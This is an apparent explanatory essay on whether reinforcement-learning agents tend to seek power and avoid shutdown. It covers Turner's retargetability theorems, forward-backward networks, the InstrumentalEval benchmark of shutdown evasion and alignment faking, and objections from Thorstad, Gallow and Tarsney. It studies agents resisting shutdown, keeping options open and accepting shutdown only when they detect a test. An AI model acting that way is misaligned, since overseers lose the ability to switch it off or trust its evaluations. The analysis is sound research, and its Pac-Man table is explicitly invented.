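Marklund and colleagues take their arcade examples from experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, in which agents played Atari games for rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the player has to jump to catch a suspect hiding in a window. The agent walked back and forth under the window without catching him. The first case matches the theory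 well because the agent can stay on the rung for any length of time. In Marklund and colleagues' account, completing the level ends the game, so the agent could never return to the goal for a second reward. The second case is less clear because the agent sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward was also high for nearly catching the suspect.

Agents like these could reach the same states as the agents in the counting argument and then behave quite differently. Ladders are useful for many rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so agents trained on those rewards would all climb them and then move on. An agent rewarded for being on the top rung could stay there, but it should learn to leave if retrained without that reward. The same change wouldn't help the key collectors, because they were already trained without any reward for keys. More varied training levels are more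 likely to help them, as they did in CoinRun.

Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and a learned reward function gives it reward for steps toward shutdown. The agent can't collect this reward after it shuts down, so it may get more if it keeps approaching shutdown without completing it.

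## How can the condition be measured, and what has been measured?

The condition compares probabilities, so we can estimate them by training many agents and counting where they end up. Turner's 2021 post calls the criterion testable for this reason. We can't try every reward function, but in a simulator we can try a variety and see how easily they redirect training. The post doesn't give a procedure, though the definitions suggest one.

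### From the definition to an experiment

1. Choose an environment and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Decide how to classify an episode before training anything. For a walking robot, "fallen" might mean that its hips are below a certain height at the last step.
2. Choose swaps that carry A into different parts of B.
3. State a family of rewards and draw some of them at random. As in the grid with two rooms, the result can depend entirely on the family.
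4. Train agents with many different seeds on each reward and on its swapped versions. Use the same settings throughout, because settings tuned for the original reward would put the swapped ones at a disadvantage.
5. For each reward, estimate the probabilities of A and B with intervals. Then count the variants that favour each set.

It also helps to log the states that each policy visits, because the count doesn't show which ones the policies share.

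### Six hundred Pac-Man agents

Suppose we train 100 agents on each of the six Pac-Man variants. The results below are invented. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions.

| Rewards for death, cherry, apple | Deaths in 100 runs | Interval | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 96 | 90–98% | death |
| 10, 0, 5 | 94 | 88–97% | death |
| 5, 10, 0 | 31 | 23–41% | survival |
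| 0, 10, 5 | 4 | 2–10% | survival |
| 5, 0, 10 | 45 | 36–55% | undecided |
| 0, 5, 10 | 7 | 3–14% | survival |

With rewards of 5, 0 and 10, the interval includes one half, and the strength of the tendency depends on whether this variant favours survival or death. If it favours survival, four of the six variants do, and swapping death with either fruit turns both death-favouring variants into survival-favouring ones. If it favours death, the variants split three to three, and only swapping death with the cherry turns all three death-favouring variants into survival-favouring ones.

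The closer a variant's true death rate is to 50%, the more runs it needs. If the rate is 30% or 70%, about 60 runs give a 90% chance that the interval will exclude 50%. At 40% or 60%, it takes about 260 runs, and at 45% or 55%, about 1,050. So 100 runs per variant are enough for the clear cases, but the undecided variant could need ten times as many.

The same 600 runs also test Turner's 2021 inequality, which fails here. The inequality requires that when death and the cherry swap rewards, agents are at least as likely to reach the cherry as they were to die before the swap. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, 96 agents died before the swap. After it, 31 died, so at most 69 can have reached the cherry.

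Confirming the inequality would be harder than refuting it. A perfectly symmetric training process satisfies it with equality, and no number of runs can prove that two probabilities are equal. If both probabilities are really 90%, 100 runs on each reward leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the difference. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 1,730 runs on each. The published condition is easier to check because it depends only on which set is more likely.

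For larger orbits, we have to sample variants. The walking robot with eight directions and a fall had 362,880 of them. If we draw 300 and find that 80% favour walking, the margin on that share is about 4.5 points, provided we have classified each variant correctly. Classifying them with 100 seeds each takes 30,000 runs. Training only one agent on each sampled variant would instead estimate the average probability of walking, which can be low even if most variants favour walking.

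Testing a random sample of the variants that favour A can put an upper limit on how often a swap fails, but it can't prove that the swap works for every variant. If the swap works for all 60 variants in the sample, we can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 5% of all variants that favour A.

### What would count against the explanation

The most informative variants give A the highest reward. Survival may be common because changing the reward can change what agents learn to do, and agents must survive to reach most rewards. If so, agents rewarded most for dying should usually die. If they survive anyway, something else is keeping them alive.

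The published condition holds trivially in that case, so an experimenter who reported only that it held would count this as a success for the theory. The experimenter also has to report how many variants favoured A and how many of those changed sides after a swap. Turner likewise concludes that if reasonable objectives can't easily redirect training, the convergence doesn't come from the retargetability of training. For example, the hoppers stayed upright after offline training on negated rewards.

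Before drawing that conclusion, we should check the logs for how often each agent received the reward for A during training. If an agent never received it, that run is evidence about exploration.

Training with every reward set to zero gives a useful baseline. If 90% of agents survive with no reward and an average of 92% survive across the reward variants, then the network's initial behavior, the training data or the rules of the environment explain most of the survival. For walking robots, the rewards should also contain no survival bonus, and episodes should continue after a fall.

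### One network for every reward

Most of the computation goes into training again for each reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a way to train once and then compute a policy for any reward supplied later, using a pair of learned functions called a forward-backward representation.

The method calculates a policy's value by multiplying each state's reward by the discounted time the policy spends there, then adding the results. For a given policy, that time doesn't depend on the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Pac-Man who reaches the cherry after two steps and stays there spends 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 discounted steps at the cherry. One who dies after one step spends 9 discounted steps dead. If death is worth 10 and the cherry 5, the first policy is worth 40.5 and the second 90. If we swap the rewards, they are worth 81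 and 45, so we can find the better of the two policies with two multiplications and no training.

A large game has too many states and policies to store all these times, so the method compresses them. The forward function F takes the current state s, an action a and a list of d numbers z that stands for a task. The backward function B takes a possible future state s′. Training adjusts both until

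F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ the discounted time in s′ after taking a in s and then following the policy for z,

measured relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The policy for z always picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. Training uses records of moves and their results, without any rewards. To get a policy for a reward r, we average r(s)B(s) over the states in the data and use the result as z.

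If the fit is perfect, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward. Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from an imperfect fit. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an average error of 0.01, the policy falls short of the best possible total by at most 3 points, out of a maximum of 100.

One of their experiments, which is close to the running example, used 148 screen positions in the Atari game *Ms. Pacman* as goals. The player can reach them only by learning to avoid monsters. With enough dimensions, the forward-backward network matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals, so a single network learned to avoid monsters on the way to many different places.

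But all 148 goals belong to the larger set. An episode ended when a monster caught the player, and B received only the player's position, so no reward could depend on being caught. To test retargetability with this setup, an experimenter would have to include "caught" in B's input and reward it in some variants.

### Where these networks fall short

A forward-backward network is likely to do worst on shuffled rewards, which make up most of each orbit. It reduces every reward to d numbers, and a reward uncorrelated with B has the same effect as a reward of zero. Touati and Ollivier expect this compression to preserve broad patterns better than fine detail. In one maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

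*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. The grid with 24 cells and four moves would need at least 96. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are always arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the method on an environment with only three states and three actions, where it had not converged to an exact solution after 100,000 updates. They attribute this to a circular dependency: the policies depend on F, and F has to predict what those policies will do. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only where the recorded behaviour leads and then improves on that behaviour once. It converged in the same environment within 40,000 updates. Its average score was higher than the original method's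 on eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks, although several of the differences were small.

This remedy has a drawback for measuring retargetability. One-step FB evaluates an action by what the recorded behaviour would do afterwards. If the recordings show a Pac-Man who moves at random and soon gets eaten, even a good first move towards a fruit may look worthless. Policies for different rewards could then resemble each other because of the recordings.

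Scores can depend heavily on the method. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compares several methods of obtaining policies without further training, using the same tasks for each. On one walking task, the average scores range from 30 to 853 points. A network that scores 30 has probably not learned to walk, so its failure to follow new rewards would be weak evidence about anything else.

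A network also represents only one training run. Policies from the same network share its errors, so a thousand policies from one network can't replace several networks. An experimenter might train ten networks with different seeds and compute policies for all the variants from each. The result would still apply only to this kind of training. To test whether it holds for ordinary reinforcement learning, we would need to train separate agents on a sample of the same rewards.

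### Asking a humanoid to lie down

Such a comparison already exists for Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it with forward-backward representations and about 29 hours of recorded human movement. They then gave it 45 rewards for tasks such as walking in various directions, jumping, crawling, doing a handstand and lying down.

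On average, it achieved 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch on each reward with TD3, a standard algorithm. A larger version achieved 72%. Human judges thought the smaller model and the TD3 agents completed the tasks about equally often, so the scores may overstate how differently the body behaves.

Producing a policy for a new reward this way took much less computation than training a TD3 agent. Computing the policy and running it for one episode took about 12 seconds, so a thousand rewards would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Training a TD3 agent took 30 million simulated steps per reward, so a thousand rewards with one seed each would take 30 billion steps.

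The rewards include lying down and moving in different directions, so a test could use lying down as A and the directions as B. The existing walking rewards wouldn't work because they require the head to stay above a certain height, which directly rewards being upright. An experimenter would have to replace them with rewards for direction and speed alone. Episodes always last 300 steps, so a fall doesn't cut them short.

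The recordings are a bigger problem. During training, a second network compares the model's movements with the human ones, and the model gets credit for resembling them. The judges found its movements more human-like than TD3's in 83% of comparisons. This helps in animation, but if most of the recordings show people on their feet, the model may stay upright whatever the reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with tasks that involve moving on the ground. If the model fails to lie down when rewarded for it, the recordings could therefore be the cause.

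Leaving out the recordings can also make a model collapse to a few policies. Tirinzoni and colleagues say this tends to happen to plain forward-backward models when the number of dimensions is limited and the data cover too little. A collapsed model behaves similarly under different rewards, which looks like convergence. The swapped-reward check would detect the collapse, because rewarding A would not produce A.

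Researchers have since extended the method. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) collects training data where the model is uncertain, which could help with outcomes that are hard to find. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) covers objectives whose best policy may have to act randomly. *OMG* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, lists BFM-Zero as another humanoid model of Motivo's type.

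The tester also has to choose between generality and accuracy. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward, while an older approach is limited to features chosen in advance. But *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that if we know which rewards to expect, we should optimise the representation for them. A tester who has stated a family of rewards could do this, but the measured tendency would then apply to that family, and most of the shuffled rewards would lie outside it.

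### Experiments with many rewards

No published study appears to have used forward-backward networks, or any other trained agents, to test the criterion itself.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) also sampled many reward functions in their gridworld studies, and used them to estimate the power of different positions. Since power assumes an optimal agent, the results describe the environment and the choice of rewards, and they can't show whether a learning algorithm would follow a swapped reward. Replacing the optimal agent with a learner and repeating the training with many seeds would provide most of what the test needs.

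Brown and Young's maze experiments show that changing the rewarded object can change what an agent prefers. But they compared objects with each other, not a smaller set of outcomes with a larger one, so their results don't provide the count.

### Language models under one reward

Studies of language models usually measure what a model writes instead of the outcomes it reaches. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, copying itself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. In one task, the model manages a small team and must write a progress report after a team member falls ill. The prompt warns that the boss may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested.

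*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the benchmark to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. Its developers trained the model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

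| Stage | Answers judged instrumental | 95% interval | Agreement with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell, but the exact peak is uncertain. It was highest at step 200 among 13 intermediate measurements, and the nearest measurements were 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The rate fell between supervised fine-tuning and the final model because the behaviour disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% (interval 13.2–32.9%).

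The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 68.75% of answers on average, but this is weaker evidence of reliable labels than it seems. At step 200 they agreed on 55.3% of answers, while two judges labelling independently would agree on 46% to 54%, however often the second judge found the behaviour. They agreed on 88.2% of answers for the final model and 75.0% after supervised fine-tuning, exactly as often as GPT-4o would agree with a judge that called every answer harmless.

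The judges' scores are further evidence of this. At both of those stages, the average difference between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score (0.303 and 0.224), as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. If so, Gemini's scores showed no decline because they were zero at both stages. Alparslan and colleagues recommend checking a sample of answers with human judges, which seems necessary before relying even on the direction of the change.

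Even a reliable decline would not test the retargetability condition. The 7B results come from one training sequence with one reward scheme during reinforcement learning, so they can't show what a different reward would have produced. A test would start several reinforcement-learning runs from the same saved model and give them different rewards, including some that favour the smaller set of outcomes, such as accepting shutdown. It would also need tasks in which the model can actually shut down or continue, because answering a question about avoiding shutdown is a different outcome from avoiding it.

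## Does the argument show that advanced systems will seek power?

Developers want a training process that can produce agents for many different tasks. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility is itself a source of danger. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Training that is useful for many tasks is retargetable. If developers change the reward, it produces agents that bring about different outcomes.
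2. Most outcomes lie behind states that leave more options open, such as still being switched on.
3. So training on most rewards produces agents that go to such states.
4. So the systems that people build will probably do the same.

In this argument, "seeking power" only means going to states that leave many options open, so a cleaning robot that stays switched on to finish the floor is also seeking power.

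### Where the theorem stops

Only the third step is proved, and the proof assumes the first two. In support of the first, Turner and Tadepalli argue that a useful algorithm isn't limited to training agents that clean rooms, which they think suggests that people can redirect it from one outcome to another. That seems right for the tasks people set, but the condition also covers the permuted rewards. Nobody would write most of these, and an agent might never learn some of them in training.

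The second step is plausible for staying switched on and less clear for money or computing power, which many tasks don't need. The real world is also harder to describe than a game, and Turner and Tadepalli say they don't currently see how to apply their main theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly see.

The fourth step goes beyond the mathematics, and they label part of their case for it as speculation. They suggest that a highly capable agent may come to optimise internally represented goals. Different rewards would then give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, they expect advanced reinforcement learning to produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward, though not necessarily for the one a company trains on.

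They also list situations in which their results don't apply or give no cause for concern:

- The system is aligned with human interests. We might want a robot that makes maps to prevent its own deactivation.
- The system's decision-making isn't retargetable.
- The system is retargetable over single actions but not over final outcomes.

The map-making robot is an exception because it seeks power in the formal sense while doing what people want. The theorem alone doesn't distinguish harmful power-seeking from harmless power-seeking.

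### Developers choose their rewards

Thorstad raises five objections to using power-seeking theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One, which he calls designer neutrality, bears directly on the fourth step. He argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about developers, so they show at most that developers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward may be difficult, but he thinks that claim needs an argument.

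One of Thorstad's examples is an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their toy universe, an agent can spoil a useful bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then spend that energy to restore a bit in another. The agent maximises the number of useful bits, weighted by region. If the humans' region has a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 3, the agent gains 2 points per step by moving a bit out of the humans' region. If we swap the weights, it gains 2 points per step by moving a bit in. Thorstad sees no reason in the model to expect the humans' region to have the low weight, and thinks developers could set a high one.

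That inference is too hasty for trained networks, which have no such dial. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level, although they were rewarded for getting the coin. This supports the claim that developers can fail to get the goal they want, but the evidence is experimental and does not depend on counting variants.

Turner replies that retargetability creates more ways to specify a goal wrongly. If the agent's behaviour follows the reward closely and most rewards lead to bad outcomes, developers must either know exactly what they are doing or use a process that is hard to misdirect.

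The strength of this reply depends on how mistakes arise. If each possible flaw in a reward has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping past the developers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1% with 99 possible flaws and about 63% with 9,900. But if developers get the reward wrong 5% of the time, however many wrong rewards exist, then adding more wrong rewards only divides the same 5% among more possibilities. Turner's reply works only in the first case, and counting variants can't show which case is closer to the truth.

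Developers' choices could also make the tendency stronger than the count suggests. People build agents to do work, which nearly always requires the agent to be running, so a company might never write any of the rewards that favour immediate shutdown. What companies want is therefore a good reason to expect agents to stay on while they work. It is a weaker reason to expect them to resist an operator who wants to stop them, because developers can also reward an agent for accepting shutdown.

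### Keeping options open and taking power

Even if the fourth step holds, the argument needs another step to reach catastrophe. Thorstad starts from Joe Carlsmith's argument that some misaligned systems will seek power over people and that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad says this would require many kinds of agent to pursue something so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems support weaker claims, for example that agents tend to keep their options open. Thorstad calls the substitution of these weaker claims for the stronger one "premise shifting".

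He gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

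Keeping options open doesn't clearly favour disempowering people either. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

In their paper on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment. I think a better reply can't be based on resources alone and has to start from shutdown, where the conflict with people is direct.

 

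An operator can switch an agent off only if the agent can't prevent it, so they can't both have power over shutdown. Tarsney notes that power isn't always exclusive in this way. If friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers order a pizza together, and each would give way to any other suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, they must be at least partly rivals for power. An agent that people can't switch off is a serious problem even if it takes control of nothing else. Disempowering humanity would require much more, and the theorems don't show that an agent would go that far.

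### Simple agents, simple fixes and moral agents

Thorstad's "wise fool" objection is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but describe them with simple reinforcement learning models. A sophisticated agent might weigh reasons for and against shutdown in ways that these models leave out. This objection is stronger against the 2021 theorem than the 2022 one, which assumes nothing about how an agent thinks and requires only that permuting the reward changes the result in the right way. It is still an open question whether sophisticated agents meet that requirement, so the objection becomes a challenge to the first step of the argument.

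Another objection, threat durability, is that some of the threats have easy fixes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, and by the theorem most variants of a reward favour going in.

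Defenders can say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent does, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number. Alternatively, defenders can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

The best reply is to ask what the rewards depend on. An agent trained to deliver parcels gets no reward for any number of sheep, so Dreamland wouldn't attract it. This answers the claim that Dreamland is an easy fix, but it also means accepting Thorstad's main point, because the prediction now comes from knowing what developers reward.

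Thorstad's last objection, amorality, is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour one of the three bad acts, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to commit one. Turner and Tadepalli can agree, since they exclude aligned systems. Their concern is whether training will produce a decent agent. Thorstad points to evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but he recognises that a system could understand a moral reason without being moved by it.

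### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants much of what Thorstad disputes and still finds only weak support for catastrophe. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Each possible history of the world gets a random score for how well it satisfies her. All histories have the same expected score, and the scores are independent of one another. Gallow thinks it fair to doubt that training would produce desires this random, but he sets the doubt aside.

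Gallow then asks whether Sia would choose a given act more than 1 time in n when she has n acts available. By this test, Sia favours acts that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources.

The tendency to leave less to chance can be small. Suppose Sia can choose a certain result or one of two even gambles, each between two further results. If her scores for the five results are independent draws from a normal distribution, she picks the certain result about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if she had no bias. This is because a gamble's value is the average of two scores, which is less likely to be extremely high than a single score. When shutdown has a predictable result and carrying on does not, this bias favours shutdown.

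The claim about preserving desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The tendency towards more choices is closest to Turner's results. In Gallow's model, Sia is as likely to prefer death to a given fruit, cherry or apple, as the reverse. But in Pac-Man she goes right if she prefers either fruit to death, which happens two times in three. So she can be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans and still have a strong tendency in her first move.

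Gallow separates this from survival because an act that leads to more choices can also risk death. Suppose Sia can stop safely at any time or play another round of Russian roulette, up to five rounds. She has six plans, and five of them start with a round of roulette. If all six were equally likely, she would usually play.

This depends on treating the scores as independent. With most desires we can think of, an agent would rate a death in round two much like a death in round three, so the five risky plans would count for far less. Defenders of the theorems can fairly object that Gallow's model is unrealistic here, but the same objection applies to permuting the rewards of states that look alike.

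Gallow also distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is worth pursuing, and this distinction doesn't depend on random scores. He would find a billion pounds useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, an agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first.

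### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney defends more of the original idea. Like Gallow, he considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated final goals. He requires only that permuting the utilities of outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, that no set of goals of non-zero size is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions:

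- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose that position.
- Absolute: it chooses that position with probability 1.

The results he can prove depend on the definition of "more power". In the table, a position "offers" the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it.

| Why position X gives more power than position Y | Strongest convergence |
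|---|---|
| X offers everything Y does, and more | Strict |
| X extends what Y offers in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of everything Y does, and more | Weak |
| X extends a relabelled copy of what Y offers in every direction | Strict |

The third row is close to Turner's idea of one set containing a copy of another, and its result matches the even split that a single copy guarantees. Money or computing power might fit the second row if it helps with every goal the agent could have. Survival roughly fits the first row, because a living agent can usually get whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing. But Gallow's Sia might care about being dead in itself, and doing nothing while alive wouldn't give her that. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Turner and Gallow about survival.

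Many real choices fit none of the rows. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In position Y, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, and the others then have a probability of 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes has a probability of 1 of getting an outcome it wants from X, and 4/5 from Y. For an agent that wants only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/2 from X and 3/5 from Y. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without more information about goals.

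We can better predict whether an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present situation is worth u. The agent should try whenever its chance of success is greater than u. An agent with u = 0.3 needs more than a 30% chance, and one with u = 0.95 needs more than 95%. If success would bring only enough power to be worth 0.5, the first agent would need more than a 60% chance and the second should never try.

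This answers Gallow's point about costs, but only for agents with a great deal to gain. Tarsney thinks that in a world with many powerful actors, convergence may reveal relatively little about what agents will do. He also leaves open whether real agents will have anything like random goals, and says their values may make them disinclined to seek power.

### From many rewards to one system

Thorstad asks what "most" could mean for an agent's behaviour. It can't describe the agent's own reasoning, because an agent that is unsure about its reward has already taken that uncertainty into account and has no reason to consider permutations as well. It has to describe developers or environments that could have been different. A forecast about one system needs to weight those possibilities:

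The probability that a system seeks power depends on which rewards developers are likely to train on and what training on each one produces. It equals the average, over all rewards, of the probability that training on a reward produces a system that seeks power, with each reward weighted by the probability that developers train on it.

The theorem compares outcomes across the variants of r but doesn't give either probability. We would need a record of the rewards developers use, including the mistaken ones, to estimate the first. To estimate the second, we would need to run the retargetability experiment on those rewards, in situations like those the system will meet in use. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem starts from a trained agent, but it replaces the assumption about developers with one about which goal the agent has learned.

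Tests of a system can matter more than the count. Suppose someone treats a four-to-one count as an 80% chance that a system would resist shutdown. Suppose also that a system that would resist in real use accepts shutdown in 20% of tests, while one that wouldn't resist always accepts it. If the system accepts shutdown in one test, the estimate falls to 44%. If it accepts again in a second, independent test, the estimate falls to 14%. But if a system accepts shutdown because it detects that it is being tested, a second test of the same kind adds almost no evidence.

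Tarsney responds to demands for precise figures by arguing that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason to take precautions without a forecast, but it isn't evidence for the 50% figure.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that agents at the time weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On their account, the danger should grow as training gets better at finding such sequences.

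Greater ability makes incidents possible, but a single incident can't test a claim about most rewards. If an agent disables its off switch, we learn that one training history can produce such behaviour, but not whether training on a different reward would have prevented it. An agent that shuts down when asked is equally weak evidence against the claim, since many rewards could produce such agents even if a large majority do not.
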